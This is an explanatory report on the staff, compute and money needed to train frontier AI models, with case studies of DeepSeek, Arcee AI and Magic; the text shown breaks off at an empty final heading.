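# Can small private teams train frontier AI models without a large organization?

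## What work does training a frontier model involve, and who does it?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. The best-known ones come from a few American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and several Chinese labs are some months behind. Training one means adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts text well and then until it does useful work. This takes specialized chips, a great deal of money, and people. The number of people is harder to estimate, because the leading companies employ thousands, many of whom have no part in training. Whether a small private team could do the same work depends on which jobs are indispensable.

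### From small experiments to a finished model

Work on a new model starts with much smaller ones. Testing every idea about the architecture (the layout of the network), the mix of data, and the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) at full size would cost far too much. Researchers instead train small models, compare the results, and use scaling laws, formulas fitted to a series of small runs, to predict how a large model will turn out. Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, an essay by a researcher who worked on models at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), recommends experimenting on the smallest model that gives a reliable signal. This stage produces a recipe, the full set of choices that go into a model, from architecture and data mix to the later training steps. Research scientists propose and judge the experiments, and research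 engineers write the code and get it to run, though in practice many people do both.

At the same time, engineers prepare the training data. They collect web pages, books, computer code and other material, remove duplicates and junk, score the rest for quality, and decide how much of each kind the model should see. Software does nearly all the sorting, but people have to write the filters and read samples of what gets through. The need for this work seems to be permanent. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, an archive of job advertisements, showed in August 2026 that OpenAI had been advertising for a data acquisition engineer for 2.9 years and a data infrastructure engineer for 2.1 years. Advertisements that old are probably standing invitations to any good candidate. According to Interconnects, data work is often what improves a model most, and few researchers find it glamorous.

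The next step is pretraining, the first and usually the largest training stage. The model processes trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each step the optimizer adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next token a little better. Thousands of chips do this together for weeks. Each handles only part of the job, so they must exchange results constantly, and one slow or broken chip can hold up the rest. Chips fail, and sometimes training becomes unstable and the model gets worse. Engineers on call have to notice the problem, find the cause and restart from a saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint.

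This stage employs specialists in distributed computing, networks, storage and low-level chip code. OpenAI's long-standing openings also include one for "collective communication", the software through which the chips in a cluster pool their results, and one for managing power. A company that commissions its own data centers needs people from other fields as well. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found Anthropic looking for a mechanical engineer to direct outside firms' cooling designs and three lawyers to negotiate data center contracts.

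Pretraining yields a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but does not dependably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, a reasoner or an agent. The team shows the model examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring procedure rewards the better attempts. Agents train in "environments", which are simulated workplaces such as a software project with tests that the model's code must pass. People have to build these in large numbers. Denain and Hutcheson report that in March 2026 Anthropic was hiring for one team that builds environments and manages the vendors who supply them, and for another that makes long, highly realistic ones. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had 27 openings for people who write or label data themselves; the other labs tend to outsource that work or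 hire for it less visibly.

Pretraining and post-training also run on different schedules. A lab does only a few large pretraining runs a year, so an improvement that isn't ready when one starts has to wait for the next. Post-training costs less, and a lab can add improvements almost continuously, which makes it easier for smaller organizations to attempt.

Labs evaluate models at every stage. Engineers score checkpoints on tests of areas such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. Before release, safety researchers and outside testers look for dangerous abilities and bad behavior. According to an estimate in Interconnects, a frontier lab tracks hundreds of target evaluations, and nobody has settled on the best way to manage so many.

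Ai2's Tülu 3 project, which is unusually well documented, shows how much work post-training alone can involve. A team worked on it from mid-July to November 21, 2024, and its paper had a little over 20 authors. The team skipped pretraining and started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, which are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the parameters. About 80% of its experiments used the version with 8 billion parameters and finished within a day on 8 or 32 chips. Another 19% or so used the 70-billion version and took two or three days. Only a handful used the 405-billion version, the largest, and each of those occupied 256 chips for several days. The team evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints, hundreds of them from its own experimental runs, to release a few models.

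### Counting the computation

Much of the argument about small teams turns on how much computation they need, and the usual unit is the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into a model. A simple formula, the 6ND rule, gives a good estimate for pretraining:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per active parameter per token. Making a prediction takes 2, because the chips multiply and add once for each parameter, and working out how each parameter should change takes about 4 more. Active parameters are those the model uses for each token. In many current models, known as mixture-of-experts models, they are a small share of the total, because each token passes through only a few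 of the model's many sub-networks.

Suppose a team trains a hypothetical model with 600 billion parameters, of which 30 billion are active, on 10 trillion tokens. The training compute is 6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²), or 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 600 billion parameters in this calculation would overstate the compute by a factor of 20. If each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and the team achieves 40% of that, one chip performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour (one GPU-hour), and the whole run takes 1.25 million GPU-hours. A cluster of 2,000 chips would finish in 26 days. At a rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the run would cost $2.5 million.

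This calculation depends on the employees' skill but not on how many there are. A team that achieved only 20% utilization of its chips would need twice the GPU-hours. A team with a poorer training recipe would get a weaker model from the same compute, which is called lower compute efficiency.

The sum also covers only the final run that produces the released model. It leaves out small-scale research, failed attempts, post-training, data and salaries. These omissions can be large. Ai2 ran between 100 and 600 chips throughout the four to five months of Tülu 3, or about 0.3 million to 2 million GPU-hours. That is about as much as the hypothetical pretraining run above, although Tülu 3 involved no pretraining. A published price for a frontier model can therefore be accurate for the final run but far below the cost of the whole project.

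### The core team and the company around it

The core training team designs the model, runs its training and post-trains it. A large AI company also employs sales staff, product designers, lawyers, recruiters, policy and security staff, and engineers who handle serving (running the finished model for customers).

Anthropic is the best-documented case, because it had to disclose its figures before selling shares to the public in November 2026. It had about 5,300 employees on September 30 (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*), up from about 940 at the end of 2024 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million*). OpenAI also employs several thousand people, though as a private company it does not have to publish an exact count. The Chinese lab DeepSeek had a staff of around 200 when its models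 drew worldwide attention in January 2025.

At most about 3,000 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees train models, and the number is probably much lower. IT之家's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Anthropic's study of its own workforce, puts technical teams at 56% of all staff, down from 61%. But those teams presumably include many people who build apps, keep the service running or defend the network.

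Job advertisements suggest a smaller number. In Denain and Hutcheson's March 2026 count, research accounted for 12% of Anthropic's openings and 7% of OpenAI's. Sales and related work accounted for 31% and 28%, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier, and much of the growth was in technical jobs that help customers use AI. OpenAI's 21 chip design openings were 3% of its total, which implies roughly 700 openings, only about 50 of them in research. If 12% of Anthropic's employees were researchers, there would be some 640 of them. This estimate is crude and could be too high or too low. Advertisements show whom a company wants to hire next, and one listing may lead to ten hires or none. Some researchers study questions that have little to do with the next model, while some of the engineers who keep training runs going would not count as research staff.

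The labs keep the organization of their training teams secret, so outsiders can't replace these estimates with a proper count. An Interconnects essay, based partly on off-the-record conversations with lab leaders, reports that core modeling teams stay small as their companies grow because a few people have to make the final decisions on architecture and data together. Data collection and test-writing are much easier to spread over more staff. The essay's account fits the hiring figures, but nobody else can check those conversations.

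Seniority matters as well as headcount. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of itself, found that Anthropic has been filling a smaller share of its technical jobs with junior people as AI agents work more of the hours. According to IT之家's account of the figures, juniors have fallen from 27% to 9% of new technical hires since early 2025. Hiring managers now put more weight on judgment and autonomy. A rival trying to copy Anthropic's training side would be looking mostly for experienced people, who are the scarcest.

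Even so, people cost less than compute. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.152 billion on personnel, a good part of it in shares, and $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes's report on the company's filing. *Leading AI companies*, a dataset from the research organization Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter alone, up from $433 million in all of 2023. These sums cover serving customers as well as training. A team with no customers would need no sales force and very little serving capacity, so neither Anthropic's headcount nor its budget is a fair measure of what it takes to train one model.

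### What a small team might attempt

A small private team here means one with roughly 10 to 300 people and no state backing. It could be a start-up, a volunteer collective, a project that a wealthy individual pays for, or in principle a criminal group. In a team of ten, one or two people would handle each stage of the work. The upper limit is about a third of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2024. State-backed projects are a separate problem because a state could supply chips, money and legal protection that a private group would have to find for itself.

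A small private team might try to use published methods to train a model as good as one that already exists, to stay some months behind the leaders, or to build a model more capable than any before it. People often treat these as the same task, but success at one is weak evidence that a team could do the others.

Repeating well-documented work is by far the easiest kind of training. Interconnects estimates that two to four focused engineers could apply the methods of Tülu 3, and that pushing the frontier takes ten times the resources that repeating does. The ratio is one practitioner's rule of thumb, but repeating does take fewer resources, because the team can skip most of the experiments that showed which recipe works.

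Following the frontier is harder because it keeps advancing, but followers know what is possible, can start from open-weight models, and can use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model on its index of cyber capabilities, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. A team that wants to lead has no published recipe or stronger model to learn from, and it has to pay for its own mistakes.

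### Why the number of people matters for restrictions

If governments agreed to restrict frontier development, they could count chips, at least roughly, because few companies make the most advanced ones and analysts can already follow the output from outside. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips known as TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Inspectors could also visit large data centers and use the arithmetic above to work out what a given cluster can train in a month. People are harder to count. No register lists the engineers who know how to keep a large training run going, and they can change employers or countries, taking with them tacit knowledge that nobody has fully written down. Published methods spread freely. If a frontier model needs hundreds of these specialists, authorities can watch hiring as well as chips, since it is difficult to hire that many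 scarce people without anyone noticing. But enforcement has to rely almost entirely on controlling hardware if a dozen people with rented machines are enough.

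## How many people, how much compute and how much money stood behind DeepSeek's models?

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, is the best-known example of a small team catching up with much larger ones. It released a general-purpose model, V3, in December 2024 and a reasoning model, R1, a month later. V3's reported training cost of less than $6 million startled investors, and American share prices fell sharply. The figure is credible, but it covers a single training run. DeepSeek also had about 150 researchers and engineers and thousands of chips for experiments. A hedge fund financed it without outside investors until 2026.

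### What the $5.6 million covers

The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The H800 calculates as fast as Nvidia's H100, then the standard training chip, but exchanges data with other chips more slowly because Nvidia designed it to comply with American export rules.

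Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours over a little under two months, at 3.7 days, or about 180,000 GPU-hours, per trillion tokens. Extending the length of text the model can handle took another 119,000 GPU-hours, and post-training took 5,000. The total is 2.788 million GPU-hours, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek ran its own cluster, so this is an estimate of what renting the GPUs would have cost, not what DeepSeek paid.

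The 6ND rule gives an independent check on the amount of computation:

C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Averaged over the pretraining GPU-hours, that compute comes to about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each chip, or 23% of the peak speed that Epoch AI assumed in the same check soon after R1's release. That utilization is unremarkable. If anything, the reported GPU-hours look high for a model of this design, and Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek had understated them. Some skeptics had pointed out that Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute and performed worse. Epoch AI answered that Llama lacked many of V3's architectural improvements.

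Reaching even 23% took skilled engineering. In a mixture-of-experts model, the sub-networks sit on different chips, and nearly every token has to travel between chips at layer after layer. Epoch AI calculated that just sending the tokens to their sub-networks could take more than 11 days of network time, and that all the traffic together could easily take longer than the 55-day training run. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that moves data while the chips are calculating, and arranged the model so that most of this traffic used the faster links between neighboring chips.

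DeepSeek's researchers say that their sum excludes "costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a design to see what difference it makes.) Their report describes some of this work. To test whether low-precision 8-bit arithmetic would harm the model, the team trained one model of 16 billion parameters on 1.33 trillion tokens and another of 230 billion on about 0.9 trillion, and compared each with a version trained at higher precision. If 5% to 10% of the larger model's parameters were active, the two runs at that size used 4% to 8% as much compute as V3's pretraining. A variant of the technique ruined a smaller training run.

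That testing was for one of several techniques. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that a whole team spent several months on another, which cuts the memory a model needs during long conversations. V3's post-training also used outputs from an early R1-type model, and the 5,000 GPU-hours don't include the compute used to make that model.

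### Why R1 cost so little more

R1 is V3's base model with further training, mostly reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check. The cost of this further training became public in September 2025, when the journal *Nature* published Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). According to the updated preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a first experimental model, R1-Zero, trained on 512 H800s for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. R1 used the same chips for about 80 hours, or 41,000 GPU-hours, and preparing its training examples took another 5,000 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total of 147,000 comes to $294,000.

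The $294,000 is about 5% of the price of V3, the finished model that the training started from. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* noted when the figure came out that this was on top of the roughly $6 million spent on the base model. The sum also omits DeepSeek's trial runs on older chips with a 30-billion-parameter model, which gave the team the confidence to try the method at full size.

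Before the disclosure, outsiders expected a larger number. Epoch AI guessed about $1 million, and Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek kept quiet about R1's compute to avoid revealing how many chips it owned. The final run used 512 chips, which counts against that suspicion but doesn't show how much experimenting came before.

### The hedge fund and its chips

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI in its trading. According to Patel and colleagues, High-Flyer experimented with clusters of thousands of chips and in 2021 bought 10,000 Nvidia A100s, before the United States restricted their export. In May 2023 it spun off DeepSeek to pursue more capable AI. High-Flyer funded DeepSeek itself because outside investors saw no business model, and the two companies kept sharing staff and computers.

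When DeepSeek opened, it already had a large stock of chips, people who had run big clusters, and an owner who did not need revenue soon. Most start-ups spend their first years trying to get these things. A wealthy backer could supply them to another team, but a few talented engineers with $6 million could not have reproduced DeepSeek's position in 2024.

The amount of hardware DeepSeek had by then is uncertain. Patel and colleagues estimated in January 2025 that the company had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100 and H800. They estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion (some press accounts of the same analysis gave $1.3 billion) and that operating them cost $944 million. The V3 training run would have used about 4% of those chips for two months.

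Of the estimated 50,000 chips, the analysts counted about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. Most of the rest were apparently H20s, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, and some of those were still on order. High-Flyer also used the chips for trading, and DeepSeek used them both for research and to serve customers. The article gives the results without the calculation and refers readers to SemiAnalysis's Accelerator Model for detail. The analysts say they are confident only that the company had invested more than $500 million in chips, and they introduce the 50,000 with "we believe". The $500 million figure is safer to use, though no one outside the company has confirmed either.

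Two rougher calculations rely less on SemiAnalysis. The first is the price of the V3 cluster. Dividing $1.6 billion by 50,000 chips gives a plausible $32,000 per chip, including its share of a server. At that rate, the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek reported would have cost about $65 million. The second is the cost of renting the same cluster for a full year, which would leave a team room for experiments and failures. The team would use 17.9 million GPU-hours, more than six times the V3 total, and pay about $36 million in rent. Salaries would add $40 million if 160 people cost an average of $250,000 a year, which is a guess. Making V3 from an existing base of knowledge would therefore probably cost in the high tens of millions of dollars, well above the headline figure and well below SemiAnalysis's estimate for the whole enterprise.

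### V4 took three times the compute

DeepSeek's next major version, V4, came out in April 2026, sixteen months after V3. The larger of its two models, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens (*DeepSeek-V4* technical report, 2026). By the 6ND rule, that took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times as much as V3. If DeepSeek got as much computation per hour from each chip as before, pretraining took about 7.9 million GPU-hours, which would have cost $16 million to rent. The design and possibly the hardware had changed, so the real figures could be quite different.

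The smaller model, V4-Flash, is in some ways more interesting for a team with little money. It has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, so its training took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter less than V3's. In DeepSeek's own tests, its base model still beat that of V3.2, a later version of V3, on most benchmarks. Reaching V3's level therefore took less compute than before, although staying near the leading models took more.

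V4 was also harder to train than V3, whose pretraining never required the team to return to an earlier checkpoint. During V4's pretraining, the model's error repeatedly spiked, and restarting from a checkpoint helped only temporarily. The researchers traced the spikes to extreme values in the sub-networks and to the mechanism that assigns tokens to them. They capped the extreme values and, whenever a spike began, assigned tokens using a slightly older copy of the model's parameters. Both remedies worked, though the researchers admit that they don't fully understand why. DeepSeek published them, so a rival can now copy them in an afternoon, but finding them took people who could diagnose a previously undescribed fault during an expensive run.

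DeepSeek's researchers place V4-Pro about 3 to 6 months behind the frontier. They base this on reasoning tests, in which it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.2 but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also trailed the best closed models somewhat in tests of knowledge and agentic work. In *DeepSeek V4* (2026), the newsletter ChinaTalk judges the gap to be wider. Developers choose and run such tests themselves, so 3 to 6 months is probably a favorable estimate.

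### The names on the papers

DeepSeek's technical reports list contributors, so readers can count its technical staff more precisely than at most labs. The V3 and V4 lists separate contributors by role, and asterisks mark those who had left.

| | V3 (December 2024) | V4 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute, largest model | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Pretraining GPU-hours | 2.66 million | about 7.9 million (estimate) |
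| Research and engineering names | 150 | 270 |
| of whom had left | 10 | 10 |
| Data annotation names | 31 | no separate list |
| Business and compliance names | 18 | 48 |

V3's lists add up to 199 names, more than the company's reported staff. Patel and colleagues put the staff at about 150 in January 2025, and according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Unicorn DeepSeek Is on the Hunt for 150 Engineers*, founder Liang Wenfeng gave a figure of 160 early that year. Other estimates were closer to 200. Part of the difference is that the lists include former employees. They may also include interns and High-Flyer staff, but that is a guess. V4 has no annotation list, but at least three of V3's annotators reappear under business and compliance, so the missing list doesn't show that DeepSeek had stopped labeling data.

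R1's list divides people differently, into 18 core contributors and about 175 others, and describes what each of the 18 did. Six built the reinforcement learning system and kept it stable. Most of the others led work on mathematics, code or other kinds of tasks, and one of these had proposed the learning algorithm. Two ran the data labeling, and three oversaw the final phase of training. Eighteen people is a very small team for a model that matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model on many tests, even though OpenAI had built this kind of model first. But all 18 had also worked on V3, and they were using a base model, a cluster and software that they had built with more than a hundred colleagues. The core training team for a complete model was between 18 and 150 people, and probably much nearer 150.

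The lists also show that this group was stable. About 130 of the 150 research and engineering names on the V3 list appear again on the V4 list and make up nearly half of it. Of R1's 18 core contributors, 16 were still at DeepSeek when it released V4.

The asterisks understate the losses, since people who left before contributing to V4 don't appear on its list. TechNode, citing the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, reported that at least five core researchers had left since the second half of 2025, from areas including base models and reasoning. ChinaTalk names Tencent, ByteDance and Xiaomi among the companies that hired them. Daya Guo, one of the two core R1 contributors who left, had helped show that rewarding correct answers was enough to teach a model long chains of reasoning. When a group is this small, competitors can identify its most valuable members from the author list.

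### Outside money and a larger company

By early 2026, High-Flyer's support was no longer enough for DeepSeek's ambitions. According to ChinaTalk, anonymous insiders told the Chinese news site 36Kr that DeepSeek had a serious training failure in mid-2025, while it was trying to move its training software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. ChinaTalk thinks that this probably delayed V4 by months and that DeepSeek eventually trained the model on Nvidia hardware. The insiders also said DeepSeek postponed work on generating images and other media because it was short of compute and cash. Their anonymity calls for some caution, but their account is consistent with DeepSeek's own announcement that a lack of high-end chips was limiting its V4-Pro service.

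The company began looking for investors in April 2026 so that it could train larger models, keep its staff and recruit more. The first round closed in June at 50 billion yuan, or about $7.4 billion, more than four times SemiAnalysis's estimate for all of DeepSeek's servers in early 2025. Part of the money was Liang's own. Caixin's *DeepSeek计划所有部门的规模扩大1倍 融资后大举招聘* (2026), a Chinese business report, lists him among the investors, along with Tencent, the battery maker CATL, other companies and state capital. With state investors, DeepSeek no longer quite counts as a private team without state backing. By September, according to Yicai Global, it had started raising another 50 billion yuan, at a valuation of 500 billion yuan before the new investment.

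On June 25 DeepSeek announced that it wanted to at least double the staff of every department, from deep learning research to operations and corporate functions. New recruits would take on the most important work from the start, according to AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek plans to at least double staff in all departments* (2026). In September the company advertised 150 more engineering posts, almost as many as its entire staff at the time of R1.

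The September posts were mainly for engineers who build and run back-end systems, including the computing systems behind AI agents. Cui Tianyi, who leads a new team that turns DeepSeek's models into agents, said that data, training workloads and user traffic were growing quickly and that the existing systems might not cope. DeepSeek had 129 million monthly users in June. The posts called for two to ten years of experience, whereas DeepSeek at the time of V3 had recruited heavily from top Chinese universities and paid little attention to credentials. DeepSeek has not published a headcount since early 2025, so it is unknown how close it is to doubling its staff.

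### Was the small team enough?

One reading of this history is that a small team was enough. With 150 researchers and engineers, DeepSeek made a model that performed about as well as GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. DeepSeek then matched OpenAI's o1 with R1, about four months after o1 was announced. A week after its release, R1 tied for first place in the style-adjusted ranking of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers. Anthropic had some 640 researchers in late 2026, by a rough estimate, so DeepSeek did this with a fraction of a leading lab's staff. But it was still behind OpenAI, which had already published results for o3, a considerably stronger model than o1 or R1.

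The other interpretation is that a small team was no longer enough. V4 involved 80% more researchers and engineers than V3 and arrived late. It beat other open-weight models on knowledge tests, but on agentic tests it only matched the best of them, which came from DeepSeek's Chinese competitors. The company then took outside money for the first time and set out to double in size. Liang had wanted a lab that did research and left products to others. ChinaTalk argues that DeepSeek lost staff and its lead within China because this choice left it without the revenue to compete for talent or chips.

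The evidence for the second reading is weaker than it looks. Much of the recent hiring is for serving users, and a team that never opened its model to the public could skip that work. The struggle with Huawei's chips would have slowed a company of any size. DeepSeek also hasn't clearly fallen further behind the leaders. Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that it trailed the American labs by around six months in the efficiency of its software, and DeepSeek's own estimate for V4 is a gap of 3 to 6 months on reasoning tests. These estimates measure different things, so they can't show whether the gap has grown, but they don't suggest that DeepSeek has fallen much further behind.

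Staying within about half a year of the frontier took DeepSeek roughly 150 researchers and engineers in 2024 and 270 in 2026, and the compute for its largest run tripled. Some of those 270 were surely working on other things, so the true increase in staff may be smaller. Both numbers are still within the range of a small private team, though far above a dozen people. By most accounts, DeepSeek ran short of compute and cash before it ran short of talent. It needed the cash partly to keep its staff from leaving.

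## How close to the frontier have other small companies come?

DeepSeek had about 150 researchers and engineers and a wealthy parent company when it made V3. Two American start-ups have since tried to train large models with fewer people. Arcee AI, which had about 30 employees, produced a useful open-weight model that trailed the leaders on most tests. Magic, which works on AI for coding, matched the base model of DeepSeek's V4-Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, but it took nearly two years and several much larger training runs to work out how. A few Chinese companies with hundreds of employees have come closer to the frontier than Arcee, but they spent far more.

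### Arcee bets the company

Arcee started in San Francisco in 2023 as a post-training business, adapting other developers' open-weight models for corporate customers. For that work, 64 Nvidia H100 chips were enough. By 2025 most of the best open-weight models were Chinese, and many of Arcee's American customers would not use them. In July 2025 the company had just trained its own 4.5-billion-parameter model and decided to build a much larger one from scratch. It stopped pursuing revenue, and its chief executive, Mark McQuade, told Interconnects that it committed 65% to 70% of its capital to the effort.

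The first version of the model, Trinity Large, came out in January 2026. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, describe how the team pretrained it on 17 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips. This took 33 days, according to VentureBeat, or about 1.6 million GPU-hours. The 6ND rule gives the compute:

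C ≈ 6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (17 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about 40% of what V3 took. Each chip averaged 2.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a third less than DeepSeek got from its H800s, although the B300 is roughly twice as fast. This is partly because DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic, whereas Arcee went back to 16-bit after its early runs failed. The B300 was also so new that much of the usual software did not fully support it. Arcee's technical chief, Lucas Atkins, said the team knew it wasn't getting the most out of the chips. A bigger infrastructure team might have done better, but Arcee could tolerate some waste. Atkins estimated that the run would have taken two to three months on the previous generation of chips.

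The first ten days of training Trinity Large went badly. Most of the model's layers contain 256 sub-networks, and each token passes through only four of them. After about a trillion tokens, the model began sending too many tokens to some sub-networks and almost none to others, and it stopped improving. The engineers tried several remedies, such as adjusting the parameters in smaller steps, but the fault kept coming back. With time running out, they made six changes at once, including a new balancing method that they had tested only briefly at very small scale. Training then finished without a spike in the model's error. The team had no time to test the changes separately, so nobody knows which mattered most.

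### What the $20 million covered

News reports agree that Arcee spent about $20 million but disagree about what the money covered. In April 2026 VentureBeat described it as the price of a single 33-day training run. Interconnects quotes Arcee as saying on the day of release that it covered compute, salaries, data, storage and operations for four models over six months. Dina (2026), in *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*, likewise reports that it paid for the company's entire 2025 line-up. The four models are Trinity Large, the smaller Trinity Mini and Trinity Nano, and presumably the 4.5-billion-parameter model.

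The arithmetic also suggests that the $20 million covered more than Trinity Large's pretraining. If all of it had gone to that run, Arcee would have paid more than $12 per GPU-hour, far above the normal rent. At $5 per GPU-hour, which is a guess, the run cost about $8 million. Mini and Nano each used 512 chips for a month or more, which adds around $2 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Half a year's pay for 30 people at $250,000 a year adds nearly $4 million. That would leave about $6 million for data, post-training and the failed start.

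Reports also differ on what share of Arcee's money this was, because some use the cash it had at the time and others use the total it had raised. McQuade told Fortune that the company had $30 million in the bank when it made the decision, so the $20 million it spent was about two-thirds of its cash. That was about 40% of the just under $50 million it had raised in all.

Thirteen people at Arcee worked on the model every day, but the technical report credits 66 contributors: 29 from Arcee, 7 from Prime Intellect and 30 from DatologyAI. Prime Intellect, which supplies computing clusters and training software, managed the chips, and two of its engineers head the author list. DatologyAI prepared all the pretraining data, including more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, most of it web pages rewritten by AI models. DatologyAI says it used up to 2,048 H100s at a time to generate this text,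 and the 1.6 million GPU-hours don't include that computing. The $20 million presumably includes Arcee's fees to both partners, but a supplier that wants a showcase customer may charge less than the work costs.

Arcee also drew a good deal on published research. Its engineers spent about two months choosing an architecture, largely by reading papers. They adapted DeepSeek's method for balancing sub-networks and chose the Muon optimizer partly because the Chinese company Moonshot AI had already used it on a very large model. A team of 13 couldn't have tested all these choices itself in six months.

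### How Trinity Large compared with the leaders

Arcee's target for Trinity Large was the base model of GLM-4.5, which the Chinese company Zhipu had released in July 2025. Sirovatka and colleagues report that Trinity Large reached similar scores six months later, with about 40% as many active parameters.

Pretraining had used most of the time on the cluster, so the January version, *Trinity-Large-Preview*, received only light post-training. Arcee AI's model card compares it with Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model from April 2025 that had a mixed reception. Trinity scored 63% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while Llama scored 70%. Trinity did slightly better on competition mathematics, scoring 24% to Llama's 19%.

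A reasoning version, Trinity-Large-Thinking, followed in April after more reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* compares it with Claude Opus 4.6, then one of the strongest models available. Trinity scored 91.9 on PinchBench, a test of agents, while Claude scored 93.3. Trinity came first on a test that simulates an airline's customer service. But it scored 76.3% on GPQA Diamond, a test of science questions, against Claude's 89.2%, and 83.4% on a broad test of academic knowledge, against Claude's 89.1%. OpenAI's December 2024 version of o1 scored 75.7% on GPQA Diamond, according to DeepSeek's paper on R1, so Arcee was about 15 months behind on science questions.

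Arcee chose the agent tests it published, and an outside evaluation was much less favorable. Vals AI's *Trinity Large Thinking* (2026) page gives the model 18% on Vals AI's composite index, which put it 61st out of 67 models. The index is probably a better guide to the model's general ability than Arcee's chosen tests. A small company's model can look level with the frontier on a well-chosen benchmark when it is a year or more behind in other respects.

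McQuade says Arcee aims to catch up with the Chinese open-weight models. It isn't trying to overtake OpenAI. In September 2026, investors put in at least $150 million at a valuation of more than $1 billion, according to a source who spoke to Fortune. Arcee's next model will therefore be a much weaker test of what $20 million can do.

### Magic's half-million-dollar base model

The same month, Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched the base model of DeepSeek V4-Pro with about 50 times less compute. The run used 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about half of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, and cost around $0.5 million, apparently much less than Arcee spent. A run ten times as large, which cost about $4 million, did better than every open-weight base model that Magic tested.

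"Matching" here has a narrow meaning. Exam questions are an unreliable test of a base model, because small changes in the wording of a prompt can alter its answers. Magic instead measured how well each model predicted text that had been kept out of Magic's own training data, such as private computer code and recent research papers. The measure is bits per byte:

bits per byte = −(1/B) × Σ log₂ p

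Here p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next in the text, and B is the length of the text in bytes. A token that the model gave a 50% probability adds one bit to the total, and one it gave 100% adds nothing, so lower scores are better. Dividing by bytes makes scores comparable between models that split text into different tokens.

Magic trained models of four sizes with its current recipe and fitted a scaling law to estimate how much compute the recipe needs to reach a given score. DeepSeek V4-Pro's base model scored 0.202 on private code. Magic's recipe would need about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to reach that score, according to the fit, while DeepSeek used 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 48 times as much.

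The ratio depends heavily on the text. It was 120 for computer science papers but only 21 for mathematics papers. Magic wants a model for coding and AI research, so it gives less weight to subjects such as local news and sport. DeepSeek is also a rather weak baseline on this measure. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra predicted all three main kinds of text about as well as DeepSeek or better, with less compute, and Magic's advantage over Nemotron was 15-fold on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Magic's headline claim is therefore an improvement of more than 10 times over the leading open-weight recipes, not 50. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release their base models, so the comparison can't show how Magic's recipe ranks against theirs.

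### Good prediction is not yet a good product

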